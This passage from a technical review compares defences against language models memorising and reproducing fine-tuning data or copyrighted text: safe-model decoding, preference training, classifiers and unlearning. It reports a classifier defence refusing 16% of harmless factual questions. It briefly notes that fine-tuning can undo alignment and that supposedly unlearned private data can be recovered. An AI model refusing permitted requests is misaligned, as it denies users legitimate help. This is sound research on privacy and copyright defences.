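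With raw probabilities, the paper's formal limit at the 99th percentile was 11.6 in natural logarithms, which would let a single token become about 100,000 times more probable than under the safe model. With the full method, the limit was 0.004, but it applies to relative probabilities and can't replace k in the formula above. Converting it to ordinary probabilities adds a factor that the researchers measured but did not cap.

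Protection caused little or no loss of quality in these tests. Accuracy at predicting the next token of unseen text was 50% with protection and 47% without it for abstracts, 39% and 37% for stories, and 72% and 67% for code. Resetting the tokens lowered a general-knowledge score only from 45.83% to 45.75%. However, the unprotected model had trained on only half the data, for far more epochs than most developers would use. A single model trained on all the data for two epochs would be a harder baseline to beat.

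The researchers also repeated the ID test with LoRA at rank 64 for 20 epochs. Without protection, the model still reproduced 9.8 of the 10 digits on average. With the full method, the average was 0.4. Each ID was a separate short training example. When they joined examples into long sequences, the LoRA models memorized far less.

To use this method, the firm would put all of a customer's emails in the same half. The method would not protect a support agent's phone number that appears in both halves. *Strong Copyright Protection for Language Models via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024), which describes an earlier two-model method, makes the same assumption about how the data is split. Each half would hold only 1,000 emails, a third of the number in the experiments, and the server would have to run three models for every reply.

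### Pretraining text needs a different safe model

Both halves begin from the same starting model, so neither is safe for text that model memorized in pretraining. Using the starting model as the safe model has the same problem. If a base model gives a page of a novel a probability of 0.5, even k = 1 lets the combined system output it every time. The guarantee therefore covers the emails but not the novel. An aligned starting model helps a little more, because the limit stops fine-tuning from greatly raising the probability of passages that the aligned model would rarely output.

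In *Anchored Decoding*, He, Hayase and colleagues (2026) trained a safe model with 1.8 billion weights on only public-domain and openly licensed text, then combined it with Llama 3.1 70B. For each token, the program moves from the safe model towards the larger one as far as a budget allows. Unused budget carries over to later tokens, and prompts that the larger model seems to have memorized start with a smaller budget.

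The method was tested on 16 copyrighted novels, and the comparison covered settings that removed at least 75% of the larger model's extra copying. The method's best setting scored 0.53 for factual accuracy and 4.02 out of 5 for fluency. Blocklist decoding scored 0.37 and 3.18, and the safe model alone scored 0.09 and 3.0. The method generated text about 1.1 times slower than the larger model alone.

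The experiments show a real fall in copying, but the formal guarantee is much weaker than these results suggest. Vijayavallabh's *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (2026) points out that the budget grows with the length of the answer. At a setting of 3 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), a 200-token answer has a budget of 600 nats. The safe model typically gives a 50-token window of a protected book a probability of about e⁻¹⁶⁰, so a budget of about 160 nats is enough to let a model output that window with certainty. At 3 nats per token, the guarantee excluded none of the 758 passages tested.

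Vijayavallabh proposes a method whose limit doesn't grow with the length of the output. The safe model writes n drafts and the system serves one of them, so no output can be more than n times as probable as under the safe model. With 64 drafts, k is 6. The firm could have its starting model write 64 replies and its fine-tuned model choose the best. An account number that the starting model could only guess would appear with a probability of at most 64 in a million. But no reply could be better than the best draft, and in Vijayavallabh's tests the method took about 22 times as much computing as budgeted decoding.

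### Preference training and unlearning

The remaining methods change the weights. *ParaPO* (2025) describes a variant of DPO, the preference training used in the hospital experiments, that teaches the model to prefer a paraphrase of each passage it recites. The firm could use this method on any emails that its prefix test flags.

Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *CopyShield*, compared preference training with two other defences. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on five public-domain novels for 20 epochs with a form of LoRA. Their preference training taught the models to refuse instead of continuing a book. The second defence subtracts the scores of a small model trained on the same novels. The third is a classifier that reads the model's internal state before it answers and triggers a refusal if it detects a request for the books. The table shows the average share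 of the real continuation that each model copied in long runs, and how often its answers to factual questions got stuck in repetition:

| Defence | Llama, text copied | Llama, repetition | Mistral, text copied | Mistral, repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% | 8% | 14.1% | 10% |
| Subtracting scores | 20.3% | 2% | 8.5% | 2% |
| Preference training | 0.2% | 58% | 5.5% | 10% |
| Classifier | 2.9% | 6% | 1.2% | 10% |

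Preference training almost eliminated copying in Llama but made more than half of its answers unusable. In Mistral, it reduced copying less and made fewer answers unusable. Its effect on the hospital records similarly varied with model size. The classifier worked on both models, but with Llama it also refused 16% of harmless factual questions. The Llama results come from a single seed.

Unlearning instead lowers the probability of chosen texts. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested unlearning on the postcodes, birth years, blood types and insurance numbers of invented people. After one method, the model answered questions about the postcodes with nonsense. With access to the model's raw scores, the researchers could still recover up to 97% of the postcodes, because unlearning had made the correct characters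 so improbable that they stood out, without erasing them.

Later fine-tuning can also bring the text back. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), researchers had models unlearn hazardous knowledge and then fine-tuned them on public articles. The average score of one model's answers rose from 1.27 to 6.2.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested which harmless data brings back unlearned text. The researchers made a Llama 2 model unlearn 10 of 200 invented authors, then fine-tuned it on either other facts about those authors or questions with the same wording about different authors. The questions restored more of the forgotten names. In one setting, the facts restored none, while the questions brought names back after a few updates. A firm that unlearns some templated emails could therefore bring them back by training on next year's emails, which will follow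 the same templates. Paraphrasing the texts in varied ways before unlearning made the removal last better.

Newer methods are more resistant but haven't solved the problem. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports slower recovery of the removed data than with older methods, though its method fell short of retraining without that data. *BLADE* (2026) reports that its method became less effective after one epoch of fine-tuning on the removed texts. Both tests involved fine-tuning on the removed data, which would teach any model some of it again, so Yoon and colleagues' results are stronger evidence that the information had remained.

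Unlearning exists mainly because repeating pretraining costs too much. The firm can easily repeat its fine-tuning, so it has little reason to unlearn emails.

### When other people hold or fine-tune the model

Some of these measures work only while the firm controls the program that runs the model:

| Measure | Others receive the weights | Customers fine-tune through an interface |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | They can remove it | Remains, for the texts it stores |
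| Decoding with a safe model | They can remove it | Remains, if the provider applies it to the customer's model |
| Preference training or unlearning | Stays in the weights, but fine-tuning can undo it | Fine-tuning can undo it |
| Retraining without the text | Remains | Remains |
| Differential privacy | Remains | Remains |

The first two measures leave the memorized text in the weights. Sharing the two models trained on separate halves of the emails would expose both halves without the rule that protects them. A firm that plans to share its adapter should therefore rely on masking, retraining and differential privacy.

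A provider that lets customers fine-tune its model still controls the output, so it can run the same filter on every customer's model and use a safe model that no customer can change. But a customer's fine-tuning may undo preference training, just as fine-tuning undid alignment in the ChatGPT experiments. The filter also won't recognize a customer's private records unless they are added to it, so the provider should build a separate table from each customer's fine-tuning set.
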